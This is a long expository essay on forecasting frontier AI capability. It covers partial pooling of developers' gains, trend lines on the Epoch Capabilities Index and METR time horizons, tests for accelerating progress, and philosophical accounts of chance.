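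The rule also doesn't use dates, so a rival's success three years ago counts as much as one last week. And it assumes that knowing who will release a model after the next one doesn't help predict how good the next one will be. This would be false if developers held back weak models until a rival had launched.

### Partial pooling

To forecast the size of a gain, a forecaster can use a hierarchical model with two levels. Each developer has its own mean gain, and these means vary around an overall mean. Individual releases then vary around their developer's mean:

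$$g_j\sim N(g,\tau^2),\qquad y_{ij}\sim N(g_j,\sigma^2)$$

Here, y_ij is the gain from developer j's i-th release, g_j is that developer's mean gain, g is the overall mean, and N is a normal distribution. The standard deviation (SD) between developers is τ, and the SD between releases from the same developer is σ. Fortini and Petrone justify models of this form by two judgements: that results are exchangeable within each group, and that the groups are exchangeable with one another. A forecaster who makes the second judgement thinks the developers' names give no information beyond their results.

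If developer j has averaged ȳ_j over n releases, the forecast for its next gain is

$$\hat y_j = w\,\bar y_j+(1-w)\,g,\qquad w=\frac{n\tau^2}{n\tau^2+\sigma^2}$$

Statisticians call this shrinkage, because it pulls the developer's average towards the overall mean. Both are imperfect estimates of the developer's true mean. The developer's average has an error variance of σ²/n, and the overall mean has one of τ². The weight w comes from weighting each estimate in inverse proportion to its error variance.

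In an invented example, the gain per release averages 3 index points across developers, and one developer has averaged 6 over two releases. The standard deviation is 2 within developers and 1 between them. The developer's average has an error variance of 4/2 = 2, compared with 1 for the overall mean, so the overall mean gets twice the weight. The forecast is ⅓ × 6 + ⅔ × 3 = 4.0 points. Full pooling, which ignores who trained the model, would give 3, and no pooling, which uses only this developer's releases, would give 6.

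After two releases, the developer's true mean still has a variance of 1/(2/4 + 1/1), or 0.67. The next release adds a variance of 4, so the predictive SD is √4.67 = 2.16. For a newcomer with no releases, the forecast is 3 with an SD of √(1 + 4) = 2.24. The two SDs are close because most of the uncertainty comes from variation between releases by the same developer, which a longer history doesn't reduce. The chance of a gain of at least 6 points is 18% for this developer and 9% for the newcomer. Without pooling, this developer's chance would be 50%.

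If the developer kept averaging 6 points, its own record would gradually take over:

| Releases so far | Weight on developer's own average | Forecast gain | Predictive SD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 3.0 | 2.24 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 3.6 | 2.19 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 4.0 | 2.16 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 4.5 | 2.12 |
| 10 | 0.71 | 5.1 | 2.07 |

These figures treat the overall mean and both SDs as known, but the between-developer SD is hard to estimate because there are so few frontier developers. It also has a large effect on the forecast, which after two releases would be 5.0 if this SD were 2 and 3.3 if it were 0.5.

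The usual estimate of the variance between developers takes the variance of their averages and subtracts the part that chance differences between releases would produce. With five developers, two releases each and a true between-developer SD of 1, there is a 38% chance that the subtraction would leave nothing, and the forecaster would wrongly conclude that developers don't differ at all. A safer method is to put a prior distribution on the between-developer SD and average the forecasts over its plausible values.

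In 1961, the statisticians Willard James and Charles Stein showed that shrinkage can reduce error even when the true means don't come from a common distribution. For three or more averages with equal, known error variances, their method shrinks the averages in a way that lowers the expected total squared error, whatever the true means are.

Their guarantee covers the total error, not the error for each developer, so shrinkage can make the forecast worse for an exceptional developer. In the invented example, a true mean of 6 is three SDs above the overall mean, and under the normal distribution only about one developer in 740 would be that good. A forecaster who thinks such developers are more common should choose a distribution with heavier tails, which shrinks extreme averages less.

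### A scaling model with differences between families

In *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, Cai, Cui and colleagues (2025) used partial pooling to predict benchmark scores. Their data cover 285 models in 170 families, with scores on 12 benchmarks from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of openly available models. A family is a set of models of different sizes with similar architecture and training, such as Llama 3.

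Their model gives each language model a level on several hidden skills. For a model with s parameters and t training tokens, in family l, the level of one skill is

$$\theta=\alpha_l+\beta_1\log s+\beta_2\log t+\beta_3\log s\,\log t$$

The intercept α_l is the family's advantage or disadvantage in that skill. The intercepts follow a common normal distribution (partial pooling), while the slopes β are the same for every family (full pooling). A family with better data or design therefore has the same advantage in the skill at every size. An S-shaped curve then converts the skills into an expected score, much as in the ECI, but with a minimum score that allows for guessing.

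Cai and colleagues settled on four skills, which they tied to benchmarks of mathematics, instruction following, common sense and logical reasoning. Mathematics depends more on the amount of training data (a slope of 0.77) than on model size (0.43), while common sense depends more on size (0.84) than on data (0.38). The families' intercepts are correlated across skills. Families that are strong in logical reasoning tend to be strong in mathematics and common sense too, so a score in one area helps to predict scores in another.

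To test the predictions, they withheld ten models that had smaller relatives in the data, including Llama 3 70B and Qwen2 72B, and calculated 95% prediction intervals for their scores. Nearly all the intervals contained the actual score. Most were narrow, but those for GPQA and for MuSR, a test of reasoning about stories, were wide. Scores on these two benchmarks don't rise cleanly with model size.

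This is good evidence that a family's smaller models help to predict a larger one. It is weaker evidence about frontier forecasts, where the task is usually to predict a developer's next generation of models. A family is also a much narrower grouping than a developer. Cai and colleagues count fine-tuned versions as separate families, so Llama 3 and Llama 3 Instruct have different intercepts although Meta trained both. Outsiders also seldom know how many parameters a frontier model has or how many tokens its developer trained it on.

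The shared slopes are another limitation, and Cai and colleagues suggest letting them vary between families in future work. Frontier forecasts could then allow for a developer that gains more from each increase in scale, as well as one that starts ahead.

### When developers' results move together

Cai and colleagues also assume that, once the model's parameters and the intercepts are known, one family's scores don't help predict another's. Partial exchangeability has the same consequence for developers once their success rates are known. But there are several reasons to expect frontier developers to have good and bad periods at the same time.

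Many developers depend on the same suppliers. Nvidia designs most of the chips they use, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures both Nvidia's chips and Google's, so one delay can hold up several developers' runs. Methods also spread between developers. Nearly all frontier models use the transformer, a network design that Google researchers published in 2017. The Chinese developer DeepSeek published a method for training a model comparable to OpenAI's reasoning model o1 only about four months after OpenAI previewed o1 in September 2024.

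Staff take unpublished knowledge with them when they change employers, and former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic. Developers can also copy some of a rival's progress by distillation, or training a model on another model's answers. Measurement errors can be shared too, because a flawed benchmark can shift many ECI scores at once.

A chip delay affects several developers at about the same time, whereas published methods and distillation help followers improve some months after the leader does. Competition can also make developers' results diverge, since chips that one developer buys are not available to the others.

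Partial exchangeability can't represent periods that are good or bad for everyone. If developers A and B both had a strong spring and a weak autumn, swapping A's two results but not B's would leave the probability unchanged under partial exchangeability. But someone who believes in shared causes should find the matching pattern more probable than the mismatched one.

The forecaster can allow for shared causes by adding a common shock to the hierarchical model. This is a random amount that raises or lowers every developer's gains in a given period. In the invented example, suppose that all the past releases came from a single period, so the within-developer SD of 2 doesn't include any shocks. If shocks have an SD of 1.5, they add 2.25 to the variance of each forecast for a new period:

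| Forecast | SD without shock | SD with shock |
|---|---|---|
| Next gain of the developer that averaged 6 | 2.16 | 2.63 |
| First gain of a newcomer | 2.24 | 2.69 |
| Average gain of five developers with known means | 0.89 | 1.75 |
| Best gain among five developers with the same known mean | 1.34 | 2.01 |

The forecast for a single developer widens by about a fifth, but the forecast for the average of five almost doubles in width. Averaging cancels out some of the individual luck but none of the shared luck, so the SD would stay above 1.5 no matter how many developers the forecaster included. The last row matters most for the frontier record, which depends on the best-performing developer. Shared shocks also make developers more likely to fall short together. For three developers with known means, the chance that all three gain less than expected rises from 12.5% to 21%.

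If the past releases came from many different periods, the SD of 2 would already include the shocks. The forecast for a single developer would then need no further widening, but forecasts for the average or the best of several would still need to allow for the dependence. Estimating the size of the shocks takes data from many periods, and the frontier record is only a few years long, so the estimate will depend partly on judgement.

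### Signs of a poor pooling choice

Forecasters can check how much to pool by comparing their earlier forecasts with the results. The following patterns suggest a mistake, although a handful of releases will rarely prove one:

- Forecasts for one developer keep missing in the same direction. This suggests too much pooling, but it can easily be chance. With five developers and five releases each, sound forecasts have a 28% chance of producing at least one developer whose errors all have the same sign.
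- Developers with high forecasts tend to disappoint, while those with low forecasts do better than expected. This suggests too little pooling. In the invented example, a forecaster who predicted 6 points for every developer that had averaged 6 over two releases would be 2 points too high on average.
- Newcomers' results fall outside their prediction intervals more often than established developers' results do. The between-developer SD is probably too small.
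- Most developers beat their forecasts in one period and miss them in another. The model probably needs a common shock.
- A developer's recent results look unlike its earlier ones, perhaps because it has changed its methods, as OpenAI did when it moved to reasoning models. The two periods may not belong in one group.
- The forecast changes a lot with an arbitrary choice of groups, such as whether to count Google Brain and DeepMind, which merged in 2023, as one developer or two.
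- The differences between developers shrink once the forecaster allows for their release schedules. The forecaster should then compare gains per month instead of gains per release.

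## Extrapolating from an assumed rate of progress

To forecast how high the record will be in a year, a forecaster can assume a steady rate of progress and extend a line through past results. Counting past records and pooling developers' gains don't give this forecast, because both measure a run against the record at the time. The forecaster's choices before extending the line can change the forecast by 20 points or more on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

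### Choosing the measure, the models and the window

The forecaster needs a measure on which steady progress is a straight line. Benchmark percentages are unsuitable, because a rising line eventually passes 100%. Time horizons have tended to double at regular intervals, so forecasters fit the line to the logarithm of the horizon. The ECI needs no conversion, because its S-shaped formula already turns benchmark scores into an open-ended scale. Progress that is steady on one scale may speed up or slow down on another.

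The forecaster must next choose whether to fit the trend line to all models or only to those that set records. A line fitted to all models, including small and cheap ones, describes the average release and lies well below the frontier. Using only records describes the frontier but leaves fewer data points. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compares four ways of preparing the data: models that beat all earlier ones on release, the main numbered releases of three developers, the best score available on each day, and a daily series that rises evenly from one record to the next. The evenly rising series prevents a burst of releases from looking like faster progress. Epoch reached the same broad conclusions with all four.

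The choice of which period to take results from can matter much more. Suppose a forecaster wants to predict the record for 3 September 2026, the day OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra, by extending a straight line through two earlier records. GPT-4 scored 125.8 in March 2023 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 130.0 in June 2024, 464 days later. The record therefore rose 3.3 points a year, and another 805 days at that rate gives about 137. Between o1-mini (136.6, September 2024) and GPT-5 (150.0, August 2025), the record rose 13.4 points in 329 days, or 14.8 a year. Another 392 days at that rate gives about 166. Epoch AI's page on GPT-6 Astra lists its score as 167.

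| Line | Points a year | Forecast for 3 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.3 | 137 |
| Epoch's fit to ten non-reasoning records | 6 | 145 |
| GPT-4 to GPT-5 | 10.1 | 161 |
| Epoch's fit to thirteen reasoning records | 14 | 165 |
| o1-mini to GPT-5 | 14.8 | 166 |

The line from GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet was 30 points too low, partly because GPT-4 was unusually good for its time. It was about three points above the trend that Epoch AI fitted to non-reasoning models, and this higher starting point made the line less steep. Epoch's fit depends less on GPT-4, but it would still have been 22 points too low.

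The window that worked is also easier to pick in hindsight. In August 2025, a forecaster could reasonably have started from GPT-4, reasoning that a longer record is more reliable. Their forecast would have been six points too low.

### Fitting the line

A line between two records ignores everything in between. Least squares uses all the records and picks the slope b and intercept a that minimize the squared gaps between the line and the scores:

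$$b=\frac{\sum_i (t_i-\bar t)(y_i-\bar y)}{\sum_i (t_i-\bar t)^2},\qquad a=\bar y-b\,\bar t$$

Here t_i is the release date of record i, y_i is its score, and the bars denote averages. The six reasoning-model records from o1-mini to GPT-5 give a slope of 14.0 points a year and a forecast of 165.4 for 3 September 2026.

The usual prediction interval for a new result at date t₀ is

$$a+b\,t_0\;\pm\; q\,s\,\sqrt{1+\frac1n+\frac{(t_0-\bar t)^2}{\sum_i (t_i-\bar t)^2}}$$

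where n is the number of records, s is the standard deviation of their scatter around the line, and q comes from Student's t distribution with n − 2 degrees of freedom. Under the square root, the 1 allows for the scatter of the new result, 1/n for error in the height of the line, and the last term for error in its slope. With these six records, s is 1.11 and q is 2.13 for a 90% interval. The terms under the root are 1, 0.17 and 4.02, so most of the uncertainty comes from the slope. The interval is 165.4 ± 5.4, or about 160 to 171, and Astra's 167 falls inside it.

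This backtest is imperfect because it uses the scores in Epoch's September 2026 table, which differ slightly from those a forecaster would have had in August 2025.

### Why the ordinary interval is too narrow

By September 2026, there were thirteen records to fit, and the target date was less than three months after the latest one. The same formula then gives 165.3 ± 2.4. That is too precise, because the formula assumes that the records' errors are independent, and there are good reasons to doubt this.

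Because a new record has to beat the old one, one lucky result tends to produce a run of positive errors. GPT-5.5 Pro, released on 23 April 2026, scored 1.6 points above the trend line. The line didn't reach that score until 3 June, so any record set before then had to be above the line too. Successive records can also share a pre-trained model, as GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro may.

When neighbouring errors have a correlation of ρ, n records carry roughly as much information about the height of the line as n(1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ) independent ones. With ρ at 0.5, thirteen records would be about as informative as four independent ones. The measured correlation in the thirteen records is only about 0.02, but a sample this small could easily produce a figure near zero even if the true correlation were 0.5.

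Measurement error also makes the scores dependent on one another, since one flawed benchmark can shift many of them at once. If the shared error raises the scores of recent models and lowers those of older models, the line becomes too steep while the points still lie close to it, so the error can't be detected from the scatter.

Epoch AI allows for this by re-estimating the index on 500 resampled versions of its data and fitting a new line each time. It then averages the resulting forecasts:

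$$P(\text{score}\le x)=\frac{1}{500}\sum_{j=1}^{500}T_j\!\left(\frac{x-\hat y_j(t)}{s_j}\right)$$

For resample j, ŷ_j(t) is the fitted line's value at date t, s_j is the scatter around that line, and T_j is the cumulative Student's t distribution with that fit's degrees of freedom. The left-hand side is the probability that the next record, if it comes at date t, has an ECI no higher than x. For 3 September 2026, the 90% interval is 162.0 to 170.8, almost twice as wide as the ordinary interval. Epoch downloaded the data for this fit two days before Astra's release, so Astra's score was a fair test of it.

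Even this interval assumes that the trend continues. It also applies to the next record on the day of its release, whereas many forecasting questions ask for the record standing on a fixed date. The line keeps rising after a record is set. Between September 2024 and June 2026, the standing record was on average about 32 days old, which puts it 1.3 points below the line on a typical day. Epoch's line reaches 169.9 on 31 December 2026, so a forecast of the standing record on that date should be centred nearer 168.6.

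The gap between the line and the record can be wider. No model in Epoch's table beat Claude Fable 5's 162.5 between June and the end of August, although Claude Opus 5 (161.6) and GPT-5.6 Sol (161.1) came close, and by the end of August the line was almost three points above the record. Astra then closed the gap. Claude Fable 5.2 has since outscored Astra on several benchmarks, including the coding test FrontierSWE v2 (69.9% to 65.5%, according to Hindustan Times). Epoch's line gives 168.0 for a new record on 12 November 2026, with an interval from 164.5 to 174.1.

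### Testing for a change of pace

The last step is to test whether a single line fits the whole window. An earlier Epoch AI analysis used 149 models from December 2021 to December 2025, seventeen of which set records. It compared one straight line with two lines joined at a bend. Epoch tried 5,000 dates for the bend and kept the one with the smallest squared error, 8 April 2024. The record rose by 8.3 points per year before that date and 15.5 points per year after it.

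A bent line can always fit at least as well as a straight one, so the comparison needs a penalty for the additional parameters. Epoch used two standard criteria:

$$\text{AIC}=2k-2\ln L,\qquad \text{BIC}=k\ln n-2\ln L$$

L is the likelihood of the data under the fitted model, n is the number of records, and k is the number of parameters, which is two for the straight line and four for the bent one. Lower values are better. Adding the bend reduced the AIC from 48.8 to 43.6 and the BIC from 50.4 to 47.0. By Epoch's calculation, the BIC difference corresponds to a Bayes factor of 5.7, so someone who started at even odds should become about 85% confident in the bend. That figure may be slightly too high, because trying thousands of dates makes it easier to find a bend that is due to chance, and the BIC counts the date as only one parameter.

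Epoch also resampled the data to see how much its estimates varied. The 90% interval was 1.3 to 3.1 times for the size of the speed-up and March 2023 to August 2024 for the date it began. So the evidence that progress accelerated is much stronger than the evidence for how much it accelerated or when.

A test on unseen data is closer to what a forecaster needs. For its April 2026 report, Epoch AI tested eight curves on four measures of capability. The curves ranged from a straight line to a hyperbola, which rises to infinity at a finite date. Epoch fitted each curve to the early data, measured its errors on later data, then added one more observation and repeated the process. It judged the curves mainly by their error over the six months following the data they were fitted to.

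Fitting separate lines to reasoning and non-reasoning models worked best on three of the four measures: the ECI, METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics benchmarks. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. A single line worked best on the fourth measure, which is based on the WeirdML benchmark. WeirdML allows only five attempts at working code and no external tools, and developers have not focused on this setting in reinforcement learning. It also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

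Several accelerating curves did nearly as well as the separate lines, so this test can't determine the shape of future growth. The analysts also gave reasoning models a separate line after they knew that those models had succeeded. A forecaster in early 2024 did not have that category.

*I'm confused by the change in the METR trend*, a LessWrong post, points out that the faster trend in time horizons seems to start in February or March 2024, months before OpenAI previewed o1, its first reasoning model. The early date may partly result from the geometry of the trend lines. On the day o1-mini came out, Epoch's reasoning line was 4.7 points above its non-reasoning line. If we extend both lines backwards, they cross in early February 2024. A method that allows a bend but no jump will therefore tend to put the bend around then, even if nothing changed until September. This can't fully explain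 the early date, because the post also notes that several non-reasoning models are on the faster trend.

### Doubling times for METR's horizon

If a time horizon doubles every T days, it grows by a factor of 2^(365/T) in a year. METR originally estimated a doubling every seven months, which is a factor of 3.3 a year. Its January 2026 update, *Time Horizon 1.1*, added more long tasks and gave doubling times for different periods. The last column of the table applies each doubling time to Claude Opus 4.5, a November 2025 model. METR measured that model's 50% horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes on the older set of tasks, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*.

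| Window | Doubling time | Growth in a year | Horizon a year after Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6 times | 17 hours |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9 times | 33 hours |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 17 times | 83 hours |

The longest and shortest windows give forecasts that differ almost fivefold. METR has since corrected its method, which lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%, so the 89-day doubling time may be slightly too short. As a rough cross-check, if five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the horizon, as they did when the index launched, then a rise of 14 points a year implies a doubling about every 130 days.

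New measurements can't easily show which forecast was better, because all three are above 16 hours. METR flags readings above that length as less reliable, according to Globaia, and the frontier had already reached roughly 17 hours by April 2026. These readings are less reliable because there are too few long tasks. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that the January update increased the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31.

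METR reads the horizon off a fitted curve of success against task length. Such a curve can be written as

$$P(\text{success})=\frac{1}{1+(t/h)^k}$$

where t is the length of the task, h is the 50% horizon, and k sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. METR put the length at which Opus 4.5 succeeds 80% of the time at only 27 minutes, which implies that k is about 0.58.

Suppose a later model has the same k. It would succeed on 69% of eight-hour tasks if its true horizon were 32 hours, and on 77% if it were 64 hours. With 31 such tasks, that is a difference of two or three successes, about as much as luck alone would produce. A doubling of the true horizon could therefore go unnoticed, or luck could make the horizon appear to have doubled when it had not. Opus 4.5 already showed signs of this problem, with an interval whose upper limit was over 20 hours. METR attributed this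 to noise from limited data.

### Bayesian versions of the ECI

Scores on the ECI have wide margins of error too. In July 2026, Epoch AI gave Claude Opus 5 a score of 159, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5*. The September table lists it at 161.6. At 14 points a year, that 2.6-point revision equals almost ten weeks of progress.

A Bayesian version of the index handles this by generating many sets of scores and benchmark difficulties, each plausible given the data and the prior assumptions. For each one, the forecaster identifies the models that set records, fits a line to their scores and extends it. The spread of the resulting forecasts includes uncertainty about which models were the best at the time. A trend fitted only to the published scores omits this uncertainty and tends to rely on models whose scores are too high by chance.

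Researchers have also replaced the single capability with four skills: abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge, long multi-step tasks and older question-answering tests. The four-skill version predicted scores withheld from the fit much better than a single index did. In this version, progress on long tasks seems to be speeding up, while progress on the other skills is roughly steady. The overall rate may therefore give a wrong forecast for a particular kind of work.

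This method relies more heavily on assumptions. Only 6% of the possible scores exist, and without further assumptions, repeated fits produced different sets of skills. The researchers added people's scores to the data and assumed, among other things, that experts are at least as good as non-experts at every skill. Even then, four out of ten fits placed some of the human groups and older models differently, which shifted the forecast dates for models overtaking people by months or even years.

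They also assumed that each release in a model family probably improves on the one before, and by more after a longer gap. This assumption helps to estimate the capability of a new model with few scores. But it makes the results less useful as evidence of a trend, because some of the rise over time comes from the assumption itself. Epoch's index uses no release dates, so its trend doesn't have this problem.

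Bayesian intervals can also be poorly calibrated. In the four-skill version, actual benchmark scores fell near the middle of their predicted ranges too often, which means the ranges were wider than necessary.

### Should a forecaster assume a constant rate?

A straight line has only two parameters to estimate, which is an advantage with a dozen records. More flexible curves can fit the same records equally well and then give very different forecasts. There is also a causal argument for a straight line. If developers multiply their inputs by a similar factor every year, and each multiplication adds a similar amount to the index, the index will rise linearly. The straight-line forecast was also close for Astra, though this is only one result. Starting from Fable 5's score in June, a rate of 14 points a year predicts 165.8 for Astra's release date, and double that rate predicts 169.1. Astra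 scored 167.

Changes in training methods are the best-documented reason to doubt a constant rate of progress, since the arrival of reasoning models made forecasts from earlier data badly wrong. The line from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was six points too low even though it includes that change, which weakens the argument that progress always consists of such changes and that a long enough window averages over them. A better approach is to treat the rate as constant between breaks and give some probability to a new break. If the calendar years from 2023 to 2026 count as four trials with one break, Laplace's rule gives a one-in-three chance of a break in the next year. This estimate is crude and doesn't indicate whether progress would speed up or slow down.

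The next break could be a slowdown. *METR Time Horizons*, a LessWrong post about the January update, predicts a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a large share of developers' compute. If reinforcement learning uses 1% of a run's compute, increasing it tenfold adds only 9% to the total, but if it uses 50%, the same increase makes the total five and a half times as large. One commenter on the post thought the slowdown had already begun, because horizons at 80% reliability seemed to have returned to their earlier slope after o3.

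The ECI doesn't support that reading so far. The record rose by 14.8 points a year from o1-mini to GPT-5 and by 15.8 from GPT-5 to Astra. METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic in 2026 with access to internal data, and saw no major obstacle in algorithms, compute or data over the next twelve months, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR had little confidence in this conclusion because it had changed its mind several times about the possible obstacles. Limits on inputs are therefore a stronger objection to a forecast for 2030 than to one for next spring.

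AI-assisted research could instead raise the rate. METR reported on 5 November 2026 that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. On Anthropic's own version of the ECI, growth since October 2025 has been 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR is confident that faster growth in training compute isn't the cause. It attributes about 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI, though it calls that share very uncertain.

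This is the most direct evidence of a changing rate, but outsiders can't check most of it because Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence that METR found most useful. In a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions, saying the details are commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. METR warns that the index covers tasks that are easy to verify, and that the earlier period may have been unusually slow.

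Anthropic's employees reported much larger effects, estimating that its latest model made them up to twelve times as productive. METR treats this as very weak evidence because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company by as much. METR (2026) had already criticised Anthropic's use of a staff survey in a risk report that February, citing the small sample and the difficulty of getting calibrated answers to such questions.

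Epoch's public scores give a partial check. From Claude 3 Opus to Claude Sonnet 4.5, which roughly matches METR's earlier period, Anthropic's scores rose by 12.9 points a year. From Sonnet 4.5 to Fable 5 in June 2026, they rose by 22.4 points a year, 1.7 times as fast. If the second period ends with Opus 5 in July instead, the ratio is 1.4. Some of the speedup was catching up, because Sonnet 4.5 was three points behind the record and Fable 5 set a new one. Growth in the record across all developers has sped up far less.

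However, an acceleration may be slow to appear in public scores. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi accepts that Anthropic's public models alone could fit an unchanged rate with a single jump at Claude Mythos, its most capable series. He argues that the unreleased models don't fit this explanation. If he is right, public scores should rise above the 14-point line as developers release those models or their successors.

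This dispute matters more for longer forecasts. If the rate had doubled to 28 points a year on 3 September 2026, or fallen to the old non-reasoning rate of 6 points a year, the new path would have stayed inside Epoch's 90% interval for about six months. A constant rate with a well-calibrated interval is therefore a reasonable starting point for a run due within a few months, whichever side is right. For a run two years away, the forecaster has to put explicit probabilities on faster and slower growth.

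## Whether the chance or rate behind the results is real

Both forecasting methods use a number that nobody can observe. A forecaster who counts OpenAI's record-setting flagships uses a success rate θ, and one who extends the trend line uses a rate of progress, such as 14 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Philosophers disagree about whether such numbers are facts about the world or only summaries of someone's beliefs. The answer often makes no difference to a forecast, but it matters more when a forecaster has reason to think that the future will differ from the past.

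### Chance as frequency

The simplest proposal is that a chance is a relative frequency, so the chance that an OpenAI flagship sets a frontier record is the proportion of OpenAI flagships that do. But Schwarz (2025) points out in *De Finetti's Gambit* that on this view nobody could toss a fair coin an odd number of times in total, because exactly half the tosses would have to land heads. Likewise, if a developer trained only seven flagships before closing down, its chance of setting a record would have to be a multiple of one seventh.

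Some textbooks appeal instead to the frequency that would emerge if the trials went on forever. The philosopher David Lewis replies in *A Subjectivist's Guide to Objective Chance* (1980) that there is no single sequence that would have occurred. If someone tossed a fair coin forever, countless sequences might result, with different frequencies of heads. This problem seems worse for training runs, because it is hard to say what an endless series of GPT-5 runs would consist of.

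### Chance as propensity

A propensity is the tendency of a particular set-up to produce an outcome, and even a set-up that occurs only once can have one. Lewis thinks we already have this concept. We believe that a radioactive atom has a certain chance of decaying within a year, whatever anyone thinks about it and whether or not similar atoms exist.

Chances of this kind change over time. In Lewis's example, you enter a labyrinth at 11:00 and choose each turn by tossing a coin. Your chance of reaching the centre by noon might be 42% at the start, 26% at 11:30 after some bad turns, 78% at 11:45, and 100% once you arrive at 11:49. If training runs have propensities, a run's chance of setting a record should also rise and fall before the result is final.

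Such a chance, or propensity, could be very different from an outsider's reasonable forecast. Most of what the outsider doesn't know about a run, such as its data, size and design, is already settled when the run starts. Even the random numbers used in training usually come from a formula that always gives the same sequence from the same starting value. The propensity would depend on all these facts, so it might be 3% or 97% when an outsider reasonably forecasts 75%. The outsider's 75% therefore can't simply be an estimate of how random the run is.

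### How chances should guide beliefs

Lewis argues that we understand chance best through its effect on reasonable belief. He states that effect as the Principal Principle:

$$C(A\mid XE)=x$$

If you are certain of the chance of an outcome, your credence in that outcome should equal the chance, whatever other "admissible" evidence you have. Evidence is admissible if it bears on the outcome only by bearing on its chance. Suppose you are certain that a coin is fair. You should then give heads 50% even if you learn that the coin landed heads in 86 of its last 100 tosses, because that record bears only on whether the coin is fair, which you have already decided. A witness's report of how today's toss landed is inadmissible because it bears on the outcome directly. Before a training run, the scores of earlier models would be admissible evidence about the result, but a glimpse of the finished model's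 score would not.

If you don't know the chance, you should average over the possibilities. Lewis imagines someone with a credence of 27% that the chance of heads is 50%, 22% that it is 35%, and 51% that it is 80%. Their credence in heads should be

$$0.27\times0.50+0.22\times0.35+0.51\times0.80=0.62$$

Someone who is certain that the chance is exactly 62% would make the same forecast. But if the coin lands heads, the unsure person should raise their forecast for the next toss to 68%, because heads is evidence for the higher chances. The certain person should stay at 62%. Knowing a chance therefore makes a forecast resilient to further evidence, which is a large part of what people mean when they claim to know one.

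Even some people who accept objective chances criticize the principle. Wallmann and Williamson (2019) argue that it conflicts with ordinary standards of reasonable belief when combined with subjective Bayesianism, which lets people start from any coherent degrees of belief.

### Chance as part of the best summary

Lewis later developed the best-system account, on which chances are objective but not fundamental. They are the probabilities in whichever theory best combines simplicity, informativeness and fit with everything that ever happens. A rate of 14 ECI points a year could be real in this sense if it belonged to the best summary of the whole history of AI, including the part that hasn't happened yet. The rate would be a feature of the pattern of results and would not cause them.

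This makes it easier to see why chances should guide beliefs. *From Chance to Credence* explains that a good theory should fit the world. If the best theory gives every toss a 50% chance of heads, you can infer that about half of all tosses land heads. That is a reason to give the next toss a 50% chance of heads. But this argument doesn't establish Lewis's full Principal Principle, because some events have few or no duplicates, and a belief that rests only on a frequency is less resilient than Lewis requires.

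Philosophers also raise a technical problem they call undermining. In a world with only four coin tosses, where the best theory sets the chance of heads equal to the frequency of heads, a chance of ½ means that exactly two tosses land heads. A chance of ½ also implies a 1/16 chance of four heads, but if all four tosses landed heads, the chance would have been 1. Someone who knows that the chance is ½ should therefore give four heads a credence of zero, while the Principal Principle requires 1/16. Once the first toss has landed heads, they should give heads on the second a credence of 1/3, because only one of the three remaining tosses can be heads.

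In 1994, Lewis responded by revising the principle so that credences should match the chances conditional on the theory of chance being true, which gives zero for four heads and 1/3 for the second toss. *Humean Supervenience Rebugged* (Finn, 2014) argues that this repair fails because Lewis misidentified the source of the problem. The discrepancy is tiny in a world with billions of coin tosses, but it could be larger for frontier training runs because there may never be very many of them.

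### De Finetti's denial

Bruno de Finetti stated in 1931 that "Objective probability never exists" (quoted in Dawid, 2018, *Bruno de Finetti's Objectivity*). For de Finetti, a probability is one person's degree of confidence in an event, given the information they have at the time.

Dawid stresses that this doesn't make all opinions equally good. De Finetti thought that people should base their probabilities on everything they know, including observed frequencies, but he objected to defining probability as a frequency. Dawid illustrates the difficulty, which is the reference class problem again, with a student about to take a statistics exam. The student's failure rate on other exams and other students' failure rate in statistics are both real frequencies, but neither is "the" probability that this student will fail.

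De Finetti also thought that probabilities should apply only to things people can observe. By that standard, a forecaster could give a probability to a published ECI score but not to a "true rate of progress". This fits how forecasters are scored, since a trader on Manifold wins or loses according to the score Epoch reports, and nobody ever announces the underlying rate.

### Reasoning with chances without believing in them

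The philosopher Brian Skyrms developed de Finetti's idea in a less drastic way, which he calls a pragmatic reduction of chance. He explains what someone is doing when they have beliefs about chances, without trying to define chance as anything in the world. By de Finetti's theorem, anyone who judges an unending series of results exchangeable has the same credences as someone who is unsure of a hidden success rate. They can therefore reason about the rate as a convenient way to handle their beliefs about results.

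Herrmann, Levinstein and Mohseni (2025) defend this view in *Chance is in the Map, not the Territory*. They compare chances to latitude and longitude, which are useful coordinates on a map but not lines on the ground. On their account, a doctor who gives a treatment a 60% chance of success is expressing exchangeable beliefs about patients, which have settled near 60% after many results, and need not be reporting a physical property of the drug.

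The three philosophers have doubts about both rival views. Adding any finite number of results at the start doesn't change a long-run frequency, so the frequency can be a poor guide to the results people actually see. Propensities seem to them like a mysterious addition to physics, since a coin tossed in exactly the same way twice would presumably land the same way both times. They lean towards thinking that there are no chances, but their main argument is that ordinary statistical reasoning doesn't need them. That argument doesn't depend on their objections to the rival views.

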